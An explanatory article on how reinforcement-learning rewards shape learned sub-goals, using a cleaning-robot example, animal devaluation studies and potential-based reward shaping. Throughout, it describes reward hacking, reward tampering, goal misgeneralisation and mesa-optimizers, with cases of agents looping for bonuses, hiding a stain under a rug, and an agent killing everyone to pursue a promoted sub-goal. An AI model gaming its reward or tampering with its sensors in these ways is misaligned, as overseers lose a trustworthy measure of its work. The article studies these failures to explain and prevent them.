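# How reward shapes learned sub-goals under a fixed top-level goal, and where proxies fail

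## The parts of a reward-driven goal system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system receives a number, the *reward*, as it acts, but is not shown the correct action. A designer decides what earns reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that it earns more. In the process, the system learns which intermediate steps are worth taking. This approach suits tasks with one overall purpose and many ways to achieve it. The designer fixes that purpose as the *top-level goal*, and the system learns the *sub-goals*, which are the intermediate states or tasks that serve it.

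The *intended objective* is what the designer wants to happen in the world, such as a clean building, whether or not anything measures it. A program cannot calculate reward from that objective directly, so it uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity based on camera readings, test results or ratings from people. A system that learns only from reward learns which steps matter from the proxy alone.

### A cleaning robot and its dirt camera

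*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate how machine learning systems can go wrong. Suppose a similar robot has to keep a whole building clean. Its camera software recognises dirty patches of floor. The robot earns a reward of 1 each time a patch that registered as dirty stops registering as dirty, and 0 on every other step. It must also reach rooms, empty its dust bin when it fills up and recharge its battery when it runs down, but none of these tasks earns a reward.

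A chain of six links runs from the designer's purpose to the robot's wheels:

| Link | What it is | In the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | What the designer wants to happen in the world | A clean building |
| Sensor | Anything that turns the state of the world into the signal behind the reward | The camera and its dirt-recognition software |
| Reward | The number the system receives at one step of training | 1 for each patch that stops registering as dirty, otherwise 0 |
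| Learned value | An estimate of the total reward to come from a given state onward | The worth of standing at the kitchen door with an empty bin |
| Sub-goal | An intermediate state or task that the system pursues for what it should lead to | Reach the kitchen, empty the bin, recharge |
| Action | What the system does at one step | Drive forward, turn, run the brush |

"Sensor" here includes a suite of tests that grades a program, a human rater, and a reward model, which is a network that predicts what a human rater would say. Amodei and colleagues point out that something physical has to compute the reward, although textbooks usually treat it as given by the environment. A lens and a chip compute the robot's reward, and both are inside the building it cleans.

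### States, returns and values

The mathematics needed is small, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives it in its current form. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$: where the robot stands, how full its bin is, how much charge it has, where the dirt lies. The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that chooses an action $a_t$, usually a neural network whose parameters training adjusts. The action earns a reward $r_t$. The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

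$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the system looks. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the quicker route is slightly better. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the episode ends at the next step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a horizon of about two seconds.

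The *value* of a state is the return to expect from it when the system follows its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the only dirt left in the building be four patches just inside the kitchen, each taking one step to clean. At the kitchen door with an empty bin, the robot's return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729$, or about 3.44. In the corridor, three steps away, it is $0.9^3$ times that, about 2.51. If the robot is at the kitchen door with a full bin, it has to make a six-step round trip to the emptying station before it can pick anything up, so its return is $0.9^6 \times 3.44$, about 1.83.

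The reward rule contains nothing about doors or bins, but reaching the kitchen and emptying the bin are still desirable because each moves the robot to a state of higher value. The robot estimates these values from experience, through small repeated corrections.

Contrary to the simplified description so far, the robot has no direct access to the state of the building. Murphy distinguishes the hidden state of the world from the observation, which may be noisy or partial. For example, a picture of a door might have come from any of several corridors. The policy therefore acts on an internal summary of past observations. The robot's reward also depends on observations, while the intended objective concerns the building itself. Amodei and colleagues note that, in principle, there is always a reward function over actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. However, this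 function often involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use in practice, so designers settle for a partial measure.

### Where the fixed goal sits

Someone who says that a system has a fixed top-level goal can mean either of two quite different things.

In an *explicit goal system*, the agent represents its goal internally. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length design study for benevolent AI, describes an agent that holds a picture of the desired state of the world and another of the actual state, predicts the outcomes of its actions, and picks actions whose predicted outcome is the desired state. The top-level goal, or "supergoal", is desirable regardless of what it leads to. A sub-goal inherits its desirability from the goal it serves. If B is predicted to lead to A, and A is desirable, then B is desirable for as long as A stays desirable and the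 prediction holds. A sub-goal can also be the end that another sub-goal serves. For example, driving to the emptying station is a means to emptying the bin, which is itself a means to cleaning the kitchen.

Sub-goals in such a system change with the agent's beliefs, while the top-level goal stays fixed. A robot on its way to clean the kitchen drops that sub-goal as soon as it learns the kitchen is already clean. False beliefs produce bad sub-goals. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet sets the sponge on fire. With unlimited computing power, the agent would not need sub-goals, because it could score every action directly by its predicted effect on the top-level goal.

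An explicit goal can still be about the wrong thing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares two designs. One agent plans to get high output from a reward button. The other, an idea from Daniel Dewey, predicts the outcome of each plan and evaluates it with a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that it already has. With the first design, the robot would forecast tomorrow's camera readings, so a plan to cover a stain with a rug would score well. With the second, it would forecast and score the state of the floor itself, so covering the stain wouldn't improve the score. Both designs have a fixed, explicit goal. The second is better, but someone still has to supply the utility function, and it can't just score what the camera reports.

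In a *trained system*, the fixed part is the training process's reward rule, which sits outside the agent. It consists of code that converts camera readings into ones and zeros, and an algorithm that uses them to change the policy's parameters. Murphy writes the learning step as a function that takes the old parameters, the action, the agent's internal state and the reward, and returns new parameters. The policy itself takes the internal state and returns an action, and the mathematics does not require it to represent reward, dirt or clean buildings. If an engineer removed the reward program after training, the robot would go on driving and brushing exactly as before.

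*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word *optimizer* for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure, so behaviour that happens to maximise something is not enough. Yudkowsky illustrates a similar distinction with a thermostat that turns on the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. It steers the room towards 73 degrees without any internal representation of a room at that temperature. A trained cleaning policy might work in the same way, as a large collection of learned responses to camera images that together produce clean floors.

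Training might also have produced a planner. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the learning algorithm the *base optimizer* and a network that does its own optimising a *mesa-optimizer*. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the objective training leaves in the planner must have helped with the training objective on the cases training covered, or selection would have removed the planner. They argue that it must also be easier to work with than the original problem, so they expect something like a good rule of thumb. In their example, a process meant to produce pizza finds an optimiser that enjoys kneading dough.

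So the goal set by the reward rule can be fixed without the policy wanting it. Here, a system wants an outcome if it represents that outcome and chooses actions because it predicts they will bring it about. The same reward rule could produce a policy that wants clean floors, high camera scores, or floors of a uniform colour, or one that wants nothing in this sense. If all of these policies earn the same reward in training, the reward rule gives no reason to prefer one over another.

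Many designs fall between the two kinds. A *goal-conditioned* policy takes a description of the goal as an extra input, and training rewards it for reaching that goal. The goal is explicit in the system, but training determines how the network uses it. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the system learns a model of its surroundings and of the reward function, and can then use that model to plan. Such a planner uses an explicit objective, but that objective is a learned estimate of the reward, which can be poor in situations the system has rarely encountered.

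### Where the chain can break

The link between the intended objective and the sensor can fail, as when the robot's camera misses the dust behind the radiators. Amodei and colleagues contrast two ways to judge the robot's work: how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours, and whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Training needs too many judgements to use the first, so it uses the second, which is quicker.

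Better eyesight would not be a full cure, because a sensor can measure the wrong quantity accurately. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) works this out for a household robot with three rooms. Say that cleaning the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. The kitchen alone then beats the attic and bedroom together, 3 to 2.5. A proxy that pays 1 for any clean room reverses the order, 1 to 2. In this setting the paper counts a proxy as hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that the true reward $J_1$ and the proxy $J_2$ rank in strictly opposite ways:

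$$J_1(S_1) > J_1(S_2) \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(S_1) < J_2(S_2)$$

If no such pair exists, a robot never lowers its true score by raising its proxy score. A system may also interfere with the camera or the program that reads it. This is called *reward tampering*, and it belongs to the same link.

Even if the camera is perfect, the link between reward and sub-goal can fail, because an important step may get the wrong value. Suppose the battery is nearly flat. The robot can clean one last patch and run out of power, for a return of 1, or spend 20 steps recharging and then clean 100 patches. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the second plan is worth about 52. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth about two millionths, so the robot cleans the one patch and runs out of power.

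A designer who notices this might reward the robot for recharging, but the robot could then return to its charger again and again while the floors get dirty. In that case, recharging has become a goal in itself. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent building a house, which should not create a sub-agent whose only goal is to build stairs. They write that sub-goals need to "point back" to the main goal but remain smaller than it, because a sub-goal that contained the whole main goal would not simplify anything.

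The remaining weak point is the gap between what was rewarded and what the system learned. Even if the camera is perfect and every sub-goal is valued correctly throughout training, the system can learn the wrong goal if all the training buildings have pale floors and dark dirt. A policy that removes dark patches would collect every available reward there, but in a building with black tiles and spilled flour, it would scrub the tiles and drive past the flour. A more accurate camera would not have helped, because the policy would have earned the same reward on the pale floors. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues a goal in new situations that matched the intended one only in training. Demski and Garrabrant observe that when a search produces optimisers, there are "two chances for misalignment" instead of one.

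## How sub-goals get their desirability from the top-level goal

An explicit planner calculates the value of a sub-goal, such as reaching the kitchen, from its model of cause and effect. Many trained systems instead store the value as a number and correct it after each attempt. The two methods give similar values while the environment and the reward stay the same. The values can differ greatly once reaching the sub-goal no longer helps achieve the top-level goal, or once the top-level goal changes.

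### Desirability along predicted causes

Yudkowsky calls the explicit version a *causal goal system*. An event gets its desirability from the goals the agent predicts it will lead to, in proportion to the agent's confidence in each prediction. In one example, a goal has a net desirability of 14.81. The agent predicts that a new event has an 83% chance of bringing it about, so the event gets a desirability of 12.29. When a change further up the chain cuts the goal's desirability to 10.06, the event's drops to 8.35. In the strictest form of this design, the agent has top-level goals, decisions, and beliefs about which events lead to which. A sub-goal is just one of those beliefs, so the agent doesn't store desires for sub-goals separately.

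Desirability usually passes along a chain of such links, but not always. Suppose charging in the storeroom gives the cleaning robot a full battery, and a full battery normally leads to clean floors. If the storeroom door locks behind the robot for the night, charging there won't lead to clean floors. A full battery is still desirable in general, but the robot should give no desirability to charging in the storeroom.

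### The agent that flashes a monitor

Yudkowsky gives an example in which the agent is wrong about a causal link. The agent has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor near the camera. It wants a loud noise, which has a desirability of 100. During a thunderstorm, it observes that a jump in brightness is followed within thirty seconds by a jump in volume, and that brighter flashes come before louder noises. It also knows that lighting up the monitor makes the camera image brighter. It concludes with 80% confidence that brightness causes noise, and estimates that, if so, the noise follows 95% of the time. But lightning produces both the light and the thunder, so lighting up the monitor can't cause a noise.

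On these beliefs, a flash of the monitor has an expected payoff of 0.80 × 0.95 × 100, or 76. Yudkowsky then allows for a 1% chance that real lightning strikes at the right moment, which is worth 0.95 to an agent that does nothing, and charges 1 for the effort of flashing. With $p$ as the confidence that brightness causes noise, his arithmetic for the net desirability $D$ of flashing comes down to one line:

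$$D(p) = 95\,[\,p + 0.01(1-p)\,] - 0.95 - 1 = 94.05\,p - 1$$

At 80% confidence, this gives 74.24, so the agent flashes the monitor. No noise follows. In 100 such cases, the hypothesis would be true in 80, and a noise would follow in 76 of those. No noise would follow in the other 4, or in the 20 cases where the hypothesis is false. The agent's confidence therefore falls to 4 in 24, or about 17%. The same calculation applies after another failure.

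| Silent flashes so far | Confidence that brightness causes noise | Net desirability of flashing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | about 17% | about 14.7 |
| 2 | about 1% | about −0.07 |

The agent stops after the second failure, because flashing is worthwhile only while $p$ is above about 1.06%. A loud noise is still worth 100 to it, but it has lost the belief that connected the monitor to the noise, so it drops the sub-goal. Yudkowsky calls this *Bayesian reinforcement*, after the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, and argues that it serves many of the functions of pain and pleasure without a separate mechanism.

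Yudkowsky argues that an agent like this need not give up too easily on activities that rarely succeed, such as exploring out of curiosity, because it can believe from the start that they rarely succeed. Suppose its programmers tell it that exploration leads to a very valuable discovery once in a thousand tries, and it is 98% confident that they are right. It would take 1,694 failures in a row to bring its confidence down to 90%, and 8,483 to bring it down to 1%. So a sub-goal can be very persistent without being an end in itself. The persistence depends on the programmers' estimate, though. If they had said one in ten, 81 failures in a row would have brought the agent's confidence down to 1%.

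### Values learned from experience

A reinforcement learner can find out which steps are worth taking without any hypotheses about causes. The standard method is *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects the value of each state using the value of the next:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the state the system just left, $s'$ is the state it reached, and $r$ is the reward it received in between. The bracket is the difference between the system's old estimate and one based on slightly more information. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets what fraction of that difference the system adds to its old estimate at each visit.

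Let the cleaning robot pass through three states in order: the corridor, the kitchen door, and a spot beside a stain. Cleaning the stain earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns anything. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and all values starting at 0, the values develop like this:

| | Corridor | Kitchen door | Beside the stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 pass | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
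| After 2 passes | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After 3 passes | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After 10 passes | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the third pass, for example, the kitchen door's desirability rises from 0.225 to 0.225 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225) = 0.45. Desirability moves back by one state per pass, so the corridor has none until the robot has completed three passes. With more passes, each state's desirability approaches 0.9 times that of the next state.

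If the stain is there on only eight visits in ten, the value of the spot beside it will stay around 0.8. A planner would store the probability of finding the stain (0.8) separately from the reward for cleaning it (1) and multiply them when needed. If the reward halved, the planner could multiply again to get the new value, but the value learner stores only the product and can't recover the two factors from it.

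The update also has no term for causation. Suppose a value learner has watched the thunderstorm and can observe only brightness. A noise worth 100 follows a bright image 95% of the time, so, ignoring discounting, the value of a bright image settles near 95. Lighting the monitor produces a bright image, so it looks worth almost as much. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each silent flash halves that value, and under Yudkowsky's costs the learner needs six failures before it stops, compared with two for the Bayesian agent. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it needs 37. Each real bolt of lightning also pushes the value back up, because the learner can't tell the two kinds of flash apart. It could if its state included its own last action.

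Even so, the learner eventually stops, because the outcomes correct it. Yudkowsky contrasts his causal design with an associative one, in which desirability spreads to anything that resembles or accompanies a desirable thing, and then stays there. An associative system would attach desirability to bright light itself and keep flashing the monitor whether or not any noise followed.

### When the end loses its worth

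Suppose the robot's values have reached their limits of 0.81 for the corridor, 0.9 for the door and 1 for the spot beside the stain. Its designers then decide that kitchen stains no longer matter, so cleaning one now earns 0. After one more full pass, the spot beside the stain has dropped to 0.5, but the corridor and the door haven't changed. On the second pass, the door drops to 0.675 and the corridor stays at 0.81. The corridor's value first falls on the third pass, to 0.71.

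The problem is worse if the robot meets the change only at the end of the route. Suppose an engineer carries it to the stain several times, and it earns nothing for cleaning. The stain's value falls towards 0, but the corridor and the door keep their old values because the robot hasn't passed through them. When the engineer puts it back in the corridor, it still sets off for the kitchen. Researchers call such stored numbers *cached* values. A planner with a model of the building needs only the new reward to update them. It works backwards from the stain to the door and the corridor, setting each value to 0 without taking a step.

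The *successor representation* falls between the two. It caches where the system will go, but not how much reward it will get there. For the corridor, it stores the discounted number of future visits to each state: 1 for the corridor, 0.9 for the door and 0.81 for the stain. To get a value, the system multiplies these by the current rewards. When the stain's reward drops to 0, the corridor's value drops to 0 at once, so the system can handle a change in the top-level goal. But if somebody bricks up the kitchen door, the stored 0.81 is wrong, and the robot has to relearn it by experience.

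*Predictive representations* (2024), a survey of such methods, describes an experiment that can distinguish the three. Subjects first learn two routes from different starting states. They then see only the later parts of the routes, where either the rewards or the connections between states have changed, and finally choose where to start. A learner that relies on cached values keeps its old preference in both conditions because it has not revisited the starting states. A planner changes its choice in both. A learner that uses the successor representation should change its choice only when the rewards have changed.

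### Outcome devaluation in animals

Psychologists had devised a test of this kind for animals long before. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of whether they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned by pressing, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by pairing the food with an injection that makes the rat sick, as Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*.

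The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it delivered nothing. If it had delivered pellets, a rat could have learned directly that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without them, it could only combine what it knew about the lever with what it had since learned about the food. As a planner would, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls in both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker aversion in the control group does not explain the difference.

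More training can remove the effect of devaluation. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe a 1982 follow-up by Adams that compared rats after 100 rewarded presses with rats after 500. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the 100-press group. The 500-press group pressed just as much whether or not they had an aversion to the food. Psychologists call this a *habit*, and Bouton notes that a rat with such a habit keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat.

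*Predictive representations* summarises an influential explanation in which the brain runs both a planner and a system of cached values, and relies on whichever is more dependable at the time. Early in training, the cached values have not settled, so the planner controls behaviour. With long practice, the cached values become reliable and take over.

The number of repetitions cannot fully explain when a habit forms. Bouton's group trained rats to press a lever only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, the rats still pressed less once the food had lost its value, so pressing had not become a habit, even though about 360 rewards can produce one when the lever is always active. With the total number of rewards held equal, rats formed a habit if they earned food during every tone but not if they earned it during only half of them. Bouton suggests that animals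 pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is certain. But when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the cage, rats formed a habit under both schedules.

Having a choice during training also seems to matter. Klossek and colleagues taught 42 children aged three and four to touch pictures of two butterflies to see clips from two cartoons, one for each butterfly. They then showed the children one of the cartoons repeatedly until it was less appealing. In a test without clips, children who had trained with both butterflies on the screen preferred the one that had led to the fresher cartoon. Children who had trained with one butterfly at a time showed no preference, though they had seen about as many clips of each cartoon as the other group.

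Some evidence goes against the simple account in which planning gives way to habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to the number of presses they made, and found that goal-directed control persisted and appeared to grow with training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) examine a further problem with studies of people in *The evaluation of devaluation*. If the procedure doesn't make the outcome unattractive enough, a person who still wants it will keep responding, and researchers may mistake this for habit. The results after moderate training are better supported. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used fullness instead of sickness, feeding mice one of two flavours for 45 minutes before each test. Mice with limited training pressed less when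 they had just filled up on the flavour the lever used to earn.

Even a goal-directed animal relies on some stored values. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues made hungry rats less hungry before testing how much they pressed a lever that had earned them food pellets. This had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. So the rats could work out the lever's value from the pellet's value, but they had to learn the pellet's value when they weren't hungry by eating it in that state.

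### Planning programs under the same test

A program that has a model of its surroundings should pass a devaluation test. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation test to check this, and Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The program can finish in either of two places. At first, one gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2, so the program learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. The experimenters then cut the first reward to 1 and, for a while, start the program only in a small zone around that place, which it cannot leave without finishing. The program can therefore learn that the reward has dropped, but it gets no new experience of the rest of the map. If it uses its model properly, it should now head for the other place from everywhere outside the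 zone.

Wan and colleagues tried three simple planners in a small grid world. All three did equally well before the change, but only one adapted. At each step, that planner picked a state at random and recalculated its value from the model, so the change was gradually reflected in the values of all the states. The second planner recalculated only the value of the state it was in, so it never updated the states outside the zone. The third used a model that predicted two steps ahead. It had learned those predictions while heading for the first place, so for states outside the zone they were still based on that behavior.

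The two failed planners mostly wandered back and forth and got no reward. A learner with no model did better than either because it kept going to the first place out of habit and collected the reward of 1.

Larger systems have had similar trouble adapting. In *The LoCA Regret*, MuZero, which learns its own model and plays Atari games very well, adapted better than the learner without a model but still fell well short of ideal on a simple task in which a car has to climb a hill. Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn models from camera images, also adapted poorly when moving a simulated two-jointed arm to a target.

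One cause is that these systems keep training on stored past experience, so outdated samples of the high reward compete with new ones. Deleting all the old data may make the network forget the rest of the map. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) removed only the old samples in the neighbourhood of new ones, and with suitable settings DreamerV2 then adapted. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that the ordinary versions of PlaNet and Dreamer still failed, and proposed splitting the model into parts that each cover some of the environment, so that new data for one part does not disturb the others.

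These tasks are small, and the remedies suggest that the problem can be fixed in them. But the tasks do show that having a model isn't enough for a planner to recompute at once. The model must also incorporate the new fact, and the calculation must reach every state the fact affects.

### The rule against promoting a sub-goal

Yudkowsky concludes from his account of desirability that there is "never any valid reason to raise any subgoal of the programmers' to supergoal ...". For example, programmers may want an agent to spend its time improving itself because a more capable agent could help people more, and may be tempted to make self-improvement a top-level goal. The agent should instead want to improve itself for the same reason the programmers do, so that it loses interest when self-improvement would no longer help people.

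His extreme case is an agent whose one top-level goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. It turns all the matter in the solar system into computer hardware, killing everyone. The person who wanted the proof also wanted people alive to read it, but that part of the purpose was lost when the sub-goal became an end in itself. A designer who rewards the cleaning robot for recharging makes the same mistake on a small scale.

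An agent may also end up with such a sub-goal without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an agent the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the agent replies that it is 6:13, because it has formed the habit of starting its answer with a six. To prevent such errors, he proposes that the agent record where each shortcut came from, so that it can discard the shortcut when the reason for it no longer holds. It should also check the whole path to the top-level goal before any major action. He claims that a well-designed system of this kind would never be more than 1% slower than an associative one. He offers this figure as a challenge to critics, without a measurement to support it.

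A temporal-difference learner keeps no such record. The kitchen door's value would be 0.9 whether it came from a stain, a charger or a mistake. The learner can still follow the rule in a weaker sense, because a state's value falls if the robot keeps returning to it and no reward follows. Yudkowsky allows for such delays, as long as the system treats an outdated sub-goal as a fault to correct. But the correction works only if the robot keeps learning, keeps visiting the state, and receives a reward that reflects the new top-level goal. If its designers freeze its parameters before deployment, the door's value will stay at 0.9, and the robot will keep going to the kitchen even when that no longer serves the top-level goal.

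Without any cached values, the robot would have to plan every action from scratch, which would take a lot of computation. As a compromise, a planner can keep the cached values up to date. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes how a system with a model can simulate experience and use it to train cached values. The one planner that adapted in the grid world worked in much the same way. Wan and colleagues also got a modified version of Dyna, an older method of this type, to adapt when its values were weighted sums of features, but they did not manage it with a neural network.

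A frozen network can follow the rule in some cases if it takes the current goal as an input or does some planning. One cannot tell from the training reward whether it does, but one can test for it as Adams and Dickinson did, by changing the value of the outcome in a separate setting, withholding feedback, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The animal experiments suggest testing each behaviour separately, since the same species can pass or fail depending on whether its training involved a choice or an uncertain reward. Experiments on rats and children cannot show whether varied goals in training would keep an artificial network flexible in the same way.

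## Adding reward for intermediate steps

In the last section, the cleaning robot's values all stayed at 0 until it had cleaned the stain for the first time. If the stain is ten correct moves away and the robot picks at random among four moves at each step, it will get there by the direct route about once in a million attempts. Designers therefore often add reward for intermediate steps, such as reaching the kitchen door, which is called *reward shaping*. This can make learning much faster, but because the sub-goal now has its own reward, the system may keep collecting it without ever reaching the top-level goal.

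### Why a single final reward teaches slowly

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, describe two difficulties with giving reward only at the end of an attempt. All failed attempts earn the same total, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from an attempt that made no progress. After a success, the learner still has to work out which of its many actions contributed.

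In their experiments, a simulated robot arm earned a reward only once an object, such as a window or a microwave door, was in its target position. Some training runs reached the target by chance and soon learned to do it reliably. Many others never reached it, so they earned no reward.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts that the program learned to ride in circles. It earned reward while riding toward the goal and lost too little while riding away to cancel the gain, so it could keep earning reward without ever arriving.

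Marklund and colleagues also describe a boat-racing game from a 2016 article by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The designers wanted the boat to complete laps as quickly as possible, but the game gave reward for hitting targets along the course. The boat learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, without completing the lap. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a football robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

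The cleaning robot would do the same if its designer added a reward of +1 each time it entered a doorway. On the route from the last section, cleaning the stain earns 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight in and cleaning is now worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 from the corridor. Stepping in and out of the doorway forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.26. The best policy under the new reward therefore never cleans the stain.

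A smaller bonus would help, but how small it must be depends on how much weight the robot gives to future reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cleaning yields a higher return than looping as long as the bonus is below about 0.19. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit falls to about 0.02 because later rounds of the loop count for more.

Giving the bonus only once would stop the looping. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus can still change which route is best. For instance, if the first visit to the storeroom door earns 1, the robot may go there before it cleans anything. The paper describes repeated per-step bonuses as the more serious problem, since they can favour longer episodes and delay the finish. The rewards generated in the study are not guaranteed to avoid either effect.

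### Bonuses that cancel

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to add reward for progress without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the system moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

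Each step's added reward is the discounted potential of the state the system enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Let $\Phi$ be 1 at the doorway and 0 everywhere else. Stepping from the corridor into the doorway earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping back out earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The loop earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

| Return from the corridor | No shaping | +1 per doorway entry | Potential of 1 at the doorway |
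|---|---|---|---|
| Go in and clean the stain | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| Step in and out for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

The proof generalises this cancellation. Over a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Both terms carry the same discount, so they cancel, leaving only the terms for the two ends of the path. If the path never ends, the factor $\gamma^T$ shrinks the final term to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is fixed before the system acts.

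The same sum applies from any state onward. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q'(s,a)$ for the same quantity with shaping. Then

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in a state, so the action with the highest $Q$ also has the highest $Q'$. If the robot starts in the doorway, for example, shaping lowers the value of cleaning the stain from 0.9 to −0.1 and the value of looping from 0 to −1, so cleaning is still ahead by 0.9. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) derive this result line by line in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*.

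*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports that Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that this is the only safe form if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards. The original theorem concerns policies that see the full state, but a robot with a camera sees only part of it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the cancellation holds for every path, whatever the system can see, so it also preserves the ranking of policies that act on a partial view.

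### Choosing the potential

No potential changes which policies are best, but some potentials speed up learning far more than others. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the value of each state under the best policy. On the robot's route, these values are the limits from the last section, such as 0.81 for the corridor and 0.9 for the door. Stepping from the corridor to the door then earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, as does every other correct move. Stepping back from the door to the corridor earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. The robot finds out about a mistake on the next step, so it no longer needs to look ahead.

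Designers use estimates of those values, such as minus the distance to the goal, because a designer who already knew the values wouldn't need to train the robot. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping with a potential has the same effect on a value learner as starting its values at $\Phi$ instead of 0. So a bad potential does no permanent harm to such a learner, because the learner corrects wrong starting values as it gains experience.

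### The end of the episode

The final term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, causes trouble when episodes end, because the system can influence which state it finishes in. Suppose that docking at a charger ends the episode, the charger is one step from the corridor, and the designer gives the docked state a potential of 1. Docking at once would earn 0.9 in shaping reward, more than the 0.81 for cleaning the stain. Forbes and colleagues explain that Marek Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero on the last step of every episode, whatever state the system is in, so that docking earns nothing.

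Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, which matters when the designer learns the potential from data. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cautions that the theory barely covers how a changing signal interacts with neural networks and stored experience, which are both standard in current systems.

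### What a half-trained system does

The theorem is about the best policies, which a system in training has not yet learned. The system reacts to rewards over short stretches, before the added terms cancel. Stepping into the doorway still earns 0.9 immediately, and the robot has to experience the −1 that follows before it can learn that the loop is worthless.

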